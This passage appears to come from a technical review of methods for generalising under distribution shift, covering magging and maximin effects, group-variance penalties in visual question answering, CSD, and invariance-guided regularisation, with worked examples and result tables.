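Bühlmann and Meinshausen argue that equal weighting is a poor way to combine fits from groups that differ, because strong effects in a small part of the data can distort the average. Their alternative, Magging, also averages the group fits, but it chooses non-negative group weights that add up to 1 and minimise the sum of squares of the combined predictions for the training inputs. This can shrink or cancel effects that differ between groups, but it keeps any effect that is the same in every group, because averaging leaves that effect unchanged.

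If features A, B and C are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, Magging gives all the weight to cluster 3, so its solution is (1, 0, 0.5). This solution gives the two test examples scores of +1 and +0.5, which classifies both correctly. Magging uses the same cluster fits as the non-i.i.d. penalty. In the simulation with 50 recordings, it also recovered the common signal quite well.

Bühlmann and Meinshausen define magging's target as the weights that explain the most variance in the least favourable group. This is a conservative choice, and if the groups' true weights can average to zero for all features at once, every weight in the target is zero. Their analysis covers linear regression, and they expect the method to extend to other models.

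### When the average is a better centre

The non-i.i.d. penalty helps only where moving from the pooled fit towards the plain average, w̄, improves predictions. If w̄ predicts the test data better than the pooled fit does, moving some of the way towards it helps for any convex loss. Moving part of the way can also help in some cases where w̄ does not predict better. For example, if the best weight for B in the test data were 0.6, the pooled fit of 1.2 and the average of 0 would be equally wrong, and the halfway point would be exactly right.

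In the parabola approximation, the plain average w̄ minimises the expected loss if a new subpopulation is equally likely to resemble any of the clusters and the clusters' losses have the same shape per example. If the test data instead contain the clusters in the same proportions as the training data, the pooled fit is better. The method therefore suits a shift in which rare subpopulations become more common, but it protects less against a subpopulation unlike any of the clusters.

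Casteels and Hellinckx compare their idea to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend appears within every group but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The invented counts below show a case where the paradox favours the plain average.

| | Dogs | Cats | Odds of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1, long muzzle | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Cluster 1, short muzzle | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Cluster 2, long muzzle | 40 | 10 | 4 |
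| Cluster 2, short muzzle | 200 | 100 | 2 |

In both clusters, a long muzzle doubles the odds that an animal is a dog, so its logistic regression weight is log 2, or 0.69. In the combined data, 140 of 350 animals with long muzzles are dogs, compared with 210 of 350 with short muzzles, so the pooled weight is −0.81. The parabola formula does not cover this case, because the clusters need different bias terms and the pooled fit has only one. The non-i.i.d. penalty pulls the weight in the right direction, from −0.81 towards 0.69.

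The reversal depends on muzzle length being the only feature. If the classifier also had a feature that distinguished the two clusters, the pooled fit would give muzzle length a weight of exactly 0.69 without any penalty. Casteels and Hellinckx form their clusters from the same image features that the classifier receives, so the pooled fit can make at least part of this correction without the penalty.

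Averaging has no such advantage when the parts differ only by chance. Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, analyse data split at random between m computers, each of which fits its own model. With many examples per parameter, the average of the m fits is about as accurate as the pooled fit. When the number of parameters is a substantial fraction of the number of examples on each computer, the average is less accurate, and in the linear models they study the loss of accuracy grows roughly in proportion to m. Averaging reduces random error but not bias, and they show that the leading bias term is m times as large as in the pooled fit. Any benefit from w̄ therefore has to come from real differences between the clusters and outweigh this loss of accuracy.

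Transfer learning has a similar condition. In *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026), pulling the weights towards an estimate from another dataset was more useful when the two datasets' true weights were close and that estimate was accurate. The advantage could disappear if either condition failed. For the non-i.i.d. penalty, then, w̄ must be near the best weights for the test data, and the clusters must be large enough to estimate w̄ well.

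### Clusters that can be separated perfectly

When a cluster is perfectly separable, its unregularised fit has no finite weights, so the w_c in the penalty is undefined. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that under gradient descent the weights keep growing, while their direction converges very slowly to that of the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. So the values the software returns depend on when it stops.

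Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculate when this happens for large datasets with normally distributed features. If the labels are unrelated to the features and the classes are equally common, the fit almost certainly has no finite solution once there is more than one feature for every two examples. The threshold is lower if one class is more common (0.255 features per example when 90% of the examples are in one class). It also falls towards zero as the features become better predictors.

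Casteels and Hellinckx's pairs of training clusters have about 0.28 features per photograph on average. If the labels were random and evenly split, the two classes would not be separable at this ratio. But cats and dogs look different, and a large enough difference lowers the ratio needed to separate them below 0.28. Image features are not normally distributed, so the calculation is only a guide.

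One separable cluster can dominate the average. Suppose that cluster 2 in the three-feature example is separable, that the software stops when the cluster's weights reach ten times those in the table, and that the pooled fit stays the same. The average becomes (4, −6, 4.5), and with αK = 0.5 the final weights are (2.5, −2.4, 3.4). The weight of B becomes negative because of a cluster with a tenth of the curvature. Magging would still return (1, 0, 0.5). Adding a cluster or enlarging its weights can move a plain average any distance, whereas Bühlmann and Meinshausen show that a new group either leaves their target unchanged or moves it closer to zero.

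According to *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018), fitted weights tend to be too large in magnitude even without complete separation, when the number of features is not small compared with the number of examples. Each cluster has the same number of features as the whole training set but fewer examples, so its weights are inflated more than those of the pooled fit.

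The obvious remedy is to use L2 in the cluster fits as well. Casteels and Hellinckx do not state whether they did, although the choice can change the method considerably. Stronger regularisation of the cluster fits brings w̄ closer to zero, and in the limit the non-i.i.d. penalty becomes ordinary L2 with λ = αK.

### Small clusters and noisy weights

Each cluster counts equally in w̄, although the clusters that k-means forms can differ a lot in size. In the clustering that Casteels and Hellinckx used to create their test set, the smallest pair of cat and dog clusters had 6,027 photographs and the largest had 11,416. They clustered the remaining photographs again to obtain the clusters for the penalty, but do not report the sizes of those clusters.

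Whether equal weights are sensible depends on why the cluster weights differ. Guerre and Wang (2026), in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights*, study averages of many group estimates. For a single parameter, the best weight for group c is proportional to

1 / (τ² + s_c²)

where τ² is the variance of the true values between groups and s_c is the standard error of the group's estimate. Take two clusters of 1,000 and 100 examples and a feature with standard deviation 1. The approximation 4/n for the squared standard error gives 0.004 and 0.04. If the true weights are identical, τ² is zero and the large cluster should count ten times as much as the small one. If τ² is 0.4, it should count only 1.09 times as much, and equal weights are almost ideal.

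Equal weighting is therefore reasonable when clusters really differ, and wasteful when the differences are mostly noise. Guerre and Wang estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance of the group estimates. Using their weights for the centre of the non-i.i.d. penalty would be a small change, and would make the result depend on the spread of the cluster weights.

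A plain average can fail when groups are very small. Pesaran and Yang consider panels in which each individual has barely as many observations as there are coefficients. Some individual fits are then so extreme that their variance is infinite. One of their applications covers 1,358 households in Nicaragua, with only two or three years of data for each. They shrink the estimates for individuals whose features vary too little to support a reliable fit. The pooled fit doesn't need this correction, because these individuals have little curvature and therefore little weight.

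The non-i.i.d. penalty also makes the noise worse because the final classifier relies most on the cluster fits where they are least accurate. If the features do not interact and the total curvature for feature j is H_j, the penalty moves that feature's weight a fraction 2αK/(H_j + 2αK) of the way from the pooled fit to the average. With αK = 0.5, this is 50% for a curvature of 1 and 91% for a curvature of 0.1. Features with little variance tend to have low curvature, and their cluster weights also have the largest standard errors. This matters for principal components, whose variances can differ by large factors unless the user rescales them.

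### Leaving out one cluster to choose α

Casteels and Hellinckx choose α by cross-validation, leaving out one cluster at a time instead of a random part of the data, so each test uses data with a different distribution from the rest. They keep the α with the highest average AUC on the clusters left out. If moving the weights towards the average does not help on unseen clusters, the procedure can select an α near zero.

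This protection requires removing the left-out cluster from the penalty as well as from the loss. Casteels and Hellinckx say that they use the same clusters for both purposes, but they don't say whether they drop the left-out cluster's w_c. In the three-feature example, suppose cluster 2 is left out, where the right weight for B is −2. The pooled fit to the other two clusters gives B a weight of 1.56. With a very large α, the weight is 1 if the penalty omits cluster 2 and 0 if the penalty includes it. The 0 is closer to −2 only because the left-out cluster's labels helped to set the centre. Validation would then overstate how well a large α works on data from a new subpopulation.

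## Training separate weights and penalising their variance

Casteels and Hellinckx fix the cluster weights before they fit the final classifier. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, instead train one classifier per group together, penalising the variance of the weights across classifiers, and apply the average classifier to new data. This raised accuracy on a shifted test set by about four percentage points when the groups followed a known source of the shift. But the training objective never favours an invariant classifier over the pooled fit, so invariance alone cannot explain the gain.

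### The objective

A network f_θ turns each input x into a list of features, and all K groups share this network. Each group e has its own linear classifier W_e, a matrix with one row of weights per class. Training chooses θ and all the W_e together to minimise

Σ_e Σ_(x,y)∈e loss(W_e f_θ(x), y) + λ Var(W_e)

The absolute variance is the average squared distance of the classifiers from their mean W̄:

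Var(W_e) = (1/K) Σ_e ‖W_e − W̄‖²

At test time the group of an input is unknown, so the method predicts with W̄ f_θ(x).

Teney and colleagues found it difficult to choose λ because the size of the weights varies widely early in training. They therefore also use a relative variance:

Var(W_e) = (1/K) Σ_e (‖W_e − W̄‖₂ / ‖W_e‖₁)²

Here ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The relative version also prevents a network from lowering the penalty just by rescaling, a problem they do not discuss. If a network multiplies all its features by 10 and divides all the classifier weights by 10, its predictions stay the same and the absolute variance falls by a factor of 100, but the relative variance does not change.

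### Forerunners

Evgeniou and Pontil tied separate weights together earlier, in *Regularized multi-task learning* (2004). They wrote the weights for each task as the sum of a shared vector and a task-specific one, w_t = w₀ + v_t, and penalised the size of both. If only the task-specific vectors are penalised, the best w₀ is the mean of the w_t, and the penalty is proportional to their variance.

Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, applied a similar model to object recognition, with image datasets in place of tasks. They trained each dataset's own vector to classify that dataset's images, and trained the shared vector to classify the images from all the training datasets so that it would work by itself on a new one. On datasets left out of training, the shared vector beat an ordinary linear classifier trained on the pooled data by 2.8% in average precision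 (a measure of ranking quality), averaged over five kinds of object.

Requiring the shared vector to classify examples by itself seems to matter. Khosla and colleagues also tried the shared vector from an earlier multi-task method without this requirement, and it did worse than the ordinary classifier. The average classifier of Teney and colleagues also has no loss of its own, so its accuracy depends on the penalty keeping the group classifiers close to it.

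### Questions with shifted answers

Teney and colleagues tested the method mainly on VQA-CP v2, a dataset of questions about pictures. Its makers rearranged an existing dataset so that the relation between question type and answer differs between the training and test data. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. A network that guesses from the first words of the question does badly on the test data.

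The dataset has 65 question types. Teney and colleagues assigned these types at random to fewer groups of equal size. In another version, they ran k-means on lists of the words in each question and assigned the resulting clusters to groups in the same way. This table gives accuracy in per cent on the "Other" questions, which exclude yes/no and number questions. The validation questions are a random part of the original training data. The grouped versions use the relative variance unless a row is labelled otherwise.

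| Training | Validation | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 54.74 | 43.33 |
| Random groups | 53.34 | 43.51 |
| k-means on question words | 54.10 | 46.35 |
| True question types | 53.87 | 47.60 |
| Absolute variance | 51.44 | 46.17 |
| No variance penalty | 40.76 | 39.14 |

Random groups gave almost the same test accuracy as ordinary training, so splitting the data and averaging the classifiers does not help by itself. Grouping by question type raised test accuracy by 4.27 points, and k-means achieved about 70% of that gain. On unshifted data, accuracy fell by 0.87 points with question types and by 1.40 points with random groups, so the loss probably comes from dividing the data between classifiers and not from giving up a useful correlation.

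Without the penalty, accuracy fell by 14 points even on the validation set. Each classifier is trained on only a few types of question, and the shared network can learn features whose weights have opposite signs in different groups. Such weights fit each group but cancel when averaged. About half of the penalty's apparent benefit, the rise from 39.14 to 43.33, therefore only returns the average classifier to the level of ordinary training.

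A separate experiment used all the questions. On "Other" questions in the test set, the method scored 47.24%, compared with 44.02% for ordinary training. Averaging the predictions of four ordinary networks achieved most of that gain, scoring 46.44%. Four networks trained with the variance penalty scored 49.18%, so the penalty improves accuracy beyond what ordinary averaging achieves. On the original dataset, without the rearrangement, the method lowered accuracy on these questions from 53.97% to 52.81%.

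Teney and colleagues leave yes/no and number questions out of most comparisons because results on them can be misleading. On yes/no questions, random guessing scores 72.9%, while one published method designed for this dataset scores 65.5%.

### How the groups and settings were chosen

Question types are a favourable choice of groups because VQA-CP's training and test data differ in exactly the relation between question type and answer. Grouping by type therefore uses knowledge of how the test data will differ. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that this partly defeats the dataset's purpose, and they used clustering to show a more general use of the method.

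Most of their clusterings, which grouped examples by the answers, the image features or combinations of these with the question words, did not help on either shifted or unshifted data. Clustering the questions by averaged word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, worked slightly less well than clustering by the words themselves. Among the question clusterings, those that matched the true types more closely tended to give higher accuracy. The successful clustering therefore still relied on someone knowing that the shortcut was in the wording of the question. This fits Lin and colleagues' proof that no method can identify the spurious features from unlabelled mixed data without further assumptions.

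With groups formed from question types, accuracy peaked at 15 groups. Teney and colleagues believe that with more groups, each has too little data and variety. They also tried assigning types to groups to make the groups' answer distributions as different or as similar as possible, but random assignment worked best.

Such settings would be hard to choose without shifted data. Ordinary training has the highest validation accuracy in the table, so a user comparing methods on the validation set would choose it over every version with groups. Teney and colleagues used the validation set to decide when to stop training, but they give no rule for choosing λ or the number of groups. The accuracies they plot for different numbers of groups match those on the test set. If they chose the number of groups with the highest accuracy in that plot, the gain of 4.27 points is somewhat optimistic.

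### Rephrased questions and combined datasets

GQA, another dataset of questions about pictures, allows cleaner groups. About 17% of its training questions come with up to three other wordings, such as "Is there a fence in the scene?" and "Do you see a fence?". Teney and colleagues made four groups of the same questions about the same pictures, worded differently in each group where another wording was available. The wording changes while the picture and the answer stay the same, which is close to intervening on the wording alone.

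| Training examples | Ordinary training | Other wordings added to the training data | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 28.42 | 27.69 | 32.91 |
| 188,000 | 43.99 | 43.85 | 45.01 |

The gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.0 as the training set grew, and it was imperceptible with the full data. This suggests that the penalty mainly helped the network learn from few examples. The GQA test questions were not shifted, so the experiment provides little evidence about robustness to distribution shift.

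In the third experiment, the two groups were the datasets VQA v2 and Visual Genome. Accuracy on VQA v2 was 63.80% with the penalty and 63.32% after ordinary training on the combined data. This gain of 0.48 points is small, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.17 and 0.35 points. On Visual Genome, the penalised network did slightly worse, at 60.54% against 61.20%.

### Why the objective does not favour invariance

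Teney and colleagues drew inspiration from invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every group. They say that their penalty "intuitively leads to" solutions of this kind, and leave guarantees to further work. The version published a year later, *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2021), instead claims that solutions satisfying the invariance principle also solve the penalised problem, but that not every solution to the penalised problem satisfies the principle.

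Even this claim holds only in special cases. The following argument is not in either version. Suppose that some features θ and a single classifier W satisfy the invariance principle. All the W_e equal W, so their variance is zero and the objective is just the total loss on the training data. Now compare the pooled fit, with the same classifier for every group. Its variance is also zero, and by definition no other features with a common classifier have a lower total loss. Therefore, for every λ,

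objective at the pooled fit ≤ objective at any invariant solution

The two are equal only if the invariant solution is a pooled fit. In the example of cows and camels, a network that ignores the background is invariant, but one that uses the background has a lower training loss and also has zero penalty. The argument applies to both absolute and relative variance.

A very large λ doesn't help, since it forces all the classifiers to coincide and the objective becomes the pooled one. Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), in *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*, prove that with the same kind of penalty and a strongly convex loss, the variance of the models shrinks at least as fast as 1/λ and their average approaches the pooled fit. A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, as the loss for logistic regression on fixed features does if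 it includes some L2 regularisation. In their setting, each phone or other device trains its own model without sharing its data. They keep the separate models because they want each one to suit its device's data, whereas Teney and colleagues keep only the average.

With λ = 0 and fixed features, each classifier is fitted to its own group, and the final classifier is the plain average of these fits. The two extremes of λ are the same as for the non-i.i.d. penalty, but in reverse order. Any gain over both extremes must come from an intermediate λ, from the way the shared features adapt to several classifiers, or from the course of training, which Teney and colleagues stop early. They found a clear optimum in λ, which is consistent with all three explanations.

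### What an intermediate penalty does to fixed features

The effect of an intermediate λ can be calculated in the parabola approximation used for the non-i.i.d. penalty. Consider a single weight, let w_e be the weight from the separate fit to group e, and let h_e be the curvature of that group's loss. Minimising the loss together with the absolute variance penalty gives an average weight of

w̄ = Σ_e g_e w_e / Σ_e g_e, where g_e = h_e / (h_e + 2λ/K)

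This derivation and the examples below are additions to the paper. When λ is close to zero, every g_e is close to 1 and the result is the plain average. When λ is very large, the g_e are proportional to the curvatures and the result is the pooled fit. If h_e is the inverse of the squared standard error s_e², then g_e is proportional to 1/(τ² + s_e²), where τ² = K/(2λ). These are Guerre and Wang's weights, with τ² as the variance of the true classifier weights between groups. Choosing λ amounts to assuming a value for this variance.

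The formula contains no measure of how much they actually differ. The next table uses five features and three groups with the same curvatures as in the earlier example (0.7, 0.1 and 0.2).

| Feature | Weights in the three groups | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | Very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, −2, 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| C | 3, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.81 | 2.3 |
| D | 2, 6, −5 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |
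| E | 0, −4, 7 | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |

D and E are equally unstable, but at λ = 0.3 D's weight falls by a third and E's rises by a third. The penalty changes how much each group counts, which can move an unstable weight in either direction. As with the non-i.i.d. penalty, if the groups have equal curvatures, the average of their weights is the same at every penalty strength. Random groups have nearly equal curvatures, which fits their lack of effect in the VQA-CP experiment.

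A correlation that occurs in only one group also survives. Suppose a feature is active only for questions containing the word "sport", and all of these are in group 1. The other groups have no curvature for this feature, so g_e is zero for them at any positive λ. Their weights for the feature therefore equal group 1's weight, and so does the average. If the method weakens the shortcut from "What sport" to "tennis", it must do so through features that are active in several groups.

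### Removing the directions in which weights vary

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, identify the same weakness in plain averaging: it keeps a group-specific feature whenever the feature correlates with the label on balance. Their method, CSD, uses the variation between groups to find what to remove. It writes each group's weights as

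w_e = w_c + W_s γ_e

where w_c is common to all groups, the columns of W_s are a few directions in which the weights may vary, and γ_e gives the position of group e along them. CSD requires w_c to be at right angles to these directions and discards everything else after training.

In the table, the groups differ only in features B and C. An exact decomposition with two directions therefore gives w_c = (1, 0, 0), which keeps the stable feature A and removes the unstable features B and C. No value of λ in the variance penalty can do this, because the weight of C never falls below 1.5.

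Piratla and colleagues simulated ten groups with one stable feature and one whose effect varied between −1 and 2. Ordinary training gave the stable and varying features weights in the ratio 1 to 0.2, and CSD reduced this to 1 to 0.03. They also tested CSD on handwritten Devanagari characters, training on 76 writers and testing on 20 others. Each writer is a group, so the method requires each character to be labelled with its writer. The table shows how each part of the method affects accuracy for the new writers, in per cent.

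| Loss on the common classifier | Loss on the group classifiers | Right-angle condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 85.5 |
| no | yes | no | 84.4 |
| no | yes | yes | 85.3 |
| yes | yes | no | 85.8 |
| yes | yes | yes | 87.3 |

The first row shows ordinary training. Training only the group classifiers and keeping their common part did worse than ordinary training, which agrees with what Khosla and colleagues found for a shared vector that had no loss of its own. Only the full method did clearly better than ordinary training.

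A decomposition with many directions removes more of the group-specific effects than a plain average does, but it leaves more noise in w_c. When Piratla and colleagues trained on speech recordings from 50 speakers, accuracy on new speakers was 72.6% with no directions, 74.1% with one and 72.3% with 24. CSD also helped little when there were very many groups. With 1,000 speakers, it raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.3%, probably because so many speakers already cover most of the variation in the test data.

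Later work on averaging whole networks gives a reason not to make the weights too similar. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) averages networks from independent training runs that start from the same initial weights. Its analysis divides the expected error of the average into four terms. The covariance between the networks' errors falls when the networks are more diverse, while another term stays small only if their weights are close enough for averaging to work. The method increases diversity, whereas a variance penalty reduces the distance between the weights. The comparison is indirect, because Teney and colleagues average only the last layer and give each copy different data. Still, the analysis offers another possible reason for an optimum at an intermediate λ, where the classifiers are similar enough to average but not identical.

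## Shrinking each feature by how much its effect varies

A stable effect and an unstable one can have the same average weight across clusters, as with features A and D in the earlier example. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much each feature's effect varies between environments, then penalising each feature in proportion to that variation. Their method, invariance-guided regularisation, applies to linear regression with known environments.

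### A separate penalty for each feature

Suppose that all variables have mean zero. In environment e, the best linear prediction of the label Y from feature j alone is βⱼᵉXⱼ, where βⱼᵉ = E_e[XⱼY]/E_e[Xⱼ²]. Write β̄ⱼ for the same coefficient in the pooled data. The variation of feature j is

w(j) = √[ (1/m) Σ_e E_e[Xⱼ²] · (βⱼᵉ − β̄ⱼ)² ]

where m is the number of environments. This is the typical difference between the prediction that suits one environment and the prediction that suits them all. The estimator then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

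½ · (average squared error over the environments) + γ Σⱼ w(j)|βⱼ|

With γ = 0, this is pooled least squares. If regressing the outcome on feature j alone gives the same coefficient in every environment, then w(j) = 0 and the feature has no penalty at any γ. Gu and colleagues scale the features to a pooled variance of 1 because the size of βⱼ depends on the feature's units.

Penalising the absolute value |βⱼ|, unlike the square in L2, can set a coefficient to exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated, each pooled coefficient shrinks towards zero by γw(j), stopping if it reaches zero. A feature therefore stays in the model only if its pooled coefficient is larger in magnitude than γ times its variation.

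### One cause and two effects

Gu and colleagues illustrate the method with one cause of the label, X₁, and two effects, X₂ and X₃:

X₁ ← ε₁

Y ← X₁ + ε₀

X₂ ← a₂ · Y + noise

X₃ ← a₃ · Y + noise

The noise gives X₂ and X₃ a variance of 1. In the first environment, a₂ and a₃ are both 2/3. In the second, a₂ is 1/2 and a₃ is 1/4. Since Y has variance 2, the one-feature coefficient of each effect is 2a.

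| Feature | Coefficient in environment 1 | Coefficient in environment 2 | Variation w(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ | 4/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| X₃ | 4/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |

The paper reports 1/4 for the variation of X₃, but its formula gives 5/12. The pooled coefficient is 11/12, and the coefficient in each of the two environments differs from it by 5/12.

As γ grows, the solution moves from the most predictive coefficients to the causal ones. The values in the next table follow from the paper's equations, with 5/12 as the variation of X₃.

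| γ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X₃ drops out first, at γ = 0.56, because its effect varies more. With the printed value of 1/4 it would drop out at 1.10. The last step is the same for both values. Gu and colleagues prove that the solution is causal once γ reaches the largest value, over the spurious features, of

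|average of E_e[Xⱼε₀]| / w(j)

For X₂ this is (7/12)/(1/6), or 3.5. For X₃ it is only 1.1, or 1.8 with the printed variation, so X₂ sets the threshold.

The best γ depends on the test data. Suppose that both effects have the same strength a in the test data and still have variance 1. The mean squared errors, again calculated here, are:

| Coefficients | a = 0.5 | a = 0.3 | a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
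| Pooled fit, γ = 0 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 3.84 |
| γ = 2 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Causal, γ = 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The intermediate solution is the best of the three when the spurious correlations weaken but keep their sign. If their sign reverses, only the causal solution keeps its accuracy. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method, FAIR, which has no gradual path through intermediate solutions. In this example, the linear version of FAIR either includes a spurious feature or eliminates it.

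### Protection against a worst case

The penalty also has a meaning that doesn't depend on causes. Compare the squared error of a predictor with the error of always predicting zero:

E[(Y − β·X)²] − E[Y²] = −2 Σⱼ βⱼE[XⱼY] + E[(β·X)²]

The label enters the right-hand side only through its covariances with the features, E[XⱼY]. Suppose that in the test data each of these covariances may differ from its pooled value by up to γw(j), while the covariances among the features stay the same. In the worst case, every one shifts in the direction opposite to the sign of βⱼ, which adds 2γw(j)|βⱼ| for each feature. The total is twice the penalised loss, apart from a constant, so minimising the penalised loss gives the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss.

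The allowance is wider for unstable features and zero for stable ones. In the example, the covariance of X₂ with the label is 4/3 in one environment and 1 in the other. At γ = 1 the allowance covers exactly this range. At γ = 3.5 it runs from 0.58 to 1.75. The covariance would be 0.58 if X₂ were linked to the label only through X₁. In that worst case X₂ adds no information beyond X₁, so the predictor drops it. The causal solution is therefore the best choice only if the expected shifts are 3.5 times as wide as the variation between the training environments.

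### Maximin effects

The comparison with predicting zero comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*. They consider data in which the true coefficients b vary between groups or over time. The explained variance of a predictor β is the amount by which it lowers the squared error below that of predicting zero. The maximin effects, which magging estimates, have the highest explained variance in the least favourable case:

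b_maximin = argmax_β min_b [explained variance of β when the truth is b]

In their two-feature example, the true coefficients are (1, η), and η varies uniformly between −4 and 6. The features are independent with variance 1. The pooled fit is (1, 1), and its explained variance is 2η, which averages 2 but falls to −8 when η is −4. The maximin effects are (1, 0), which always explain a variance of 1. This is half the pooled fit's average, but the maximin effects never do worse than predicting zero.

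Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the maximin effects are the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the possible coefficient vectors, with distance measured by the variance of the predictions. They treat maximin effects that are all zero as a warning, because an ordinary regression's predictions can then correlate negatively with the truth in some groups.

They also forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead, using the previous five minutes of returns on twelve financial instruments. Although least squares had more than half a million training observations to fit 60 coefficients, it predicted well mainly at the start of the training period and much worse on later data. The maximin estimator, which treated three consecutive blocks of the training data as groups, performed more evenly and did better on the test data.

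*Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) points out that a feature's maximin effect is non-zero if its coefficients are non-zero and have the same sign in every environment. Maximin effects protect against any mixture of the groups in the training data. The estimator of Gu and colleagues also applies the maximin principle, but its allowance γw(j) can extend beyond anything those data contain. If γ is large enough, the estimator removes even a feature whose effect has the same sign in every environment.

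### Searching small sets of features

Regressing Y on one feature at a time can make a cause's effect look unstable. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where both causes have variance 1 and their correlation is 0 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The coefficient of X₁ alone rises from 1 to 1.5, because in the second environment it includes part of the effect of X₂. The same happens to X₂, so the penalty would shrink the weights of both causes, although the equation for Y is the same in both environments. Regressing Y on both causes together gives coefficients of (1, 1) in each environment.

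Gu and colleagues therefore guarantee that the one-feature version finds the causes only if the causes are uncorrelated in every environment. For other cases they define a variation w_k(j) that uses sets of features:

1. Take every set of at most k features that contains feature j.
2. For each set, fit the best linear prediction in each environment and in the pooled data.
3. Calculate the root mean square difference between the environments' predictions and the pooled prediction.
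4. Use the smallest of these differences as w_k(j).

So a feature is not penalised if it belongs to any set of at most k features whose prediction is the same in every environment. For the two correlated causes, k = 2 is enough. In general, the method can find the causes if the identification condition holds and each cause belongs to an invariant set of at most k features. Such sets always exist when k is at least the number of causes. They can also exist for a smaller k, for example when the causes form uncorrelated blocks of at most k features. If no environment changes the label's direct or indirect causes, k = 1 is enough, because the relation between each cause and the label stays the same.

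The identification condition is necessary for every choice of k. If a spurious feature has the same one-feature coefficient in both environments, as in the earlier example with effect strengths of 0.5 and 2, its variation is zero regardless of k.

Taking the smallest difference can also reduce the penalty on spurious features. In the example with one cause and two effects, X₂ and X₃ together predict more consistently than either does alone. By the paper's formula, the variation of X₂ falls from 0.167 to 0.139 when k rises from 1 to 2, so γ must be 4.2 instead of 3.5 to reach the causal solution.

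The search takes much more computation as the feature sets get larger. With the 2,048 features that Casteels and Hellinckx use, there are 2.1 million sets of at most two features and about 1.4 billion sets of three.

### What the hardness theorem says

Limiting the search to small sets is a compromise, because Gu and colleagues prove that finding invariant sets of any size is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

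The theorem is about deciding, from the exact covariances in two environments, whether there is an invariant set of features, meaning one whose best linear coefficients are the same in both environments and not all zero. The proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into this question. In 3SAT, the task is to find true or false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". A clause with three different variables has seven satisfying combinations of values, and the proof creates one feature for each. It adds one more feature for the whole puzzle, so ten clauses become 71 features. The covariances force an invariant set to contain the additional feature and exactly one feature per clause, with no contradictions between them, so finding an invariant set solves the puzzle.

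More data would not help, because the problem already supplies the exact covariances. It stays hard in several cases that might seem easier:

- at most one non-trivial invariant set exists;
- the error variance must also be the same in both environments, as in the test of Peters and colleagues;
- each feature correlates with only a few others;
- every set that isn't invariant differs clearly between the environments.

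Gu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, getting close enough to an invariant solution is as hard as finding an exact one. In their construction, searching through small sets gives no information about whether a larger invariant set exists.

But the theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that typical datasets are hard, and it does not rule out fast methods that make additional assumptions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, assume that environments differ only in the disturbances added to the features. They prove that if an identification condition also holds, a gradient method converges to the causal coefficients in polynomial time, and two environments can be enough. In their experiments, two methods based on exhaustive search took more than half an hour with 25 features, which form 33.6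 million subsets. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) also measured exponential growth in the running time of invariant causal prediction.

In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) make the exact search more efficient by ruling out many subsets at once. Their algorithm does not need the assumption about added disturbances. The hardness theorem still applies, so some inputs may take extremely long, but a user can stop early because the algorithm reports how far its current answer could be from the best one.

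### Share prices and weather

Gu and colleagues tested their estimator on two kinds of real data, both with k = 2 and an additional lasso penalty, which penalises the absolute value of every coefficient equally. The first task was to predict the daily return of a property company's shares from 199 features, which were the same day's returns of 99 other large American companies and the previous day's returns of all 100. The data covered 800 consecutive days from August 2018.

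The first two blocks of 100 days were the training environments. The researchers used the next 200 days to choose γ and the other settings, and split the last 400 into four test periods. If the days are trading days, the test periods began around March 2020, when the pandemic drove down share prices. The researchers fitted each model 100 times, each time on 90 random days from each training block.

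The table gives the average R² in the worst test period. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting zero. Anchor regression, Causal Dantzig and DRIG are methods for environments that differ by added disturbances. PCMCI+ searches for causes in time series.

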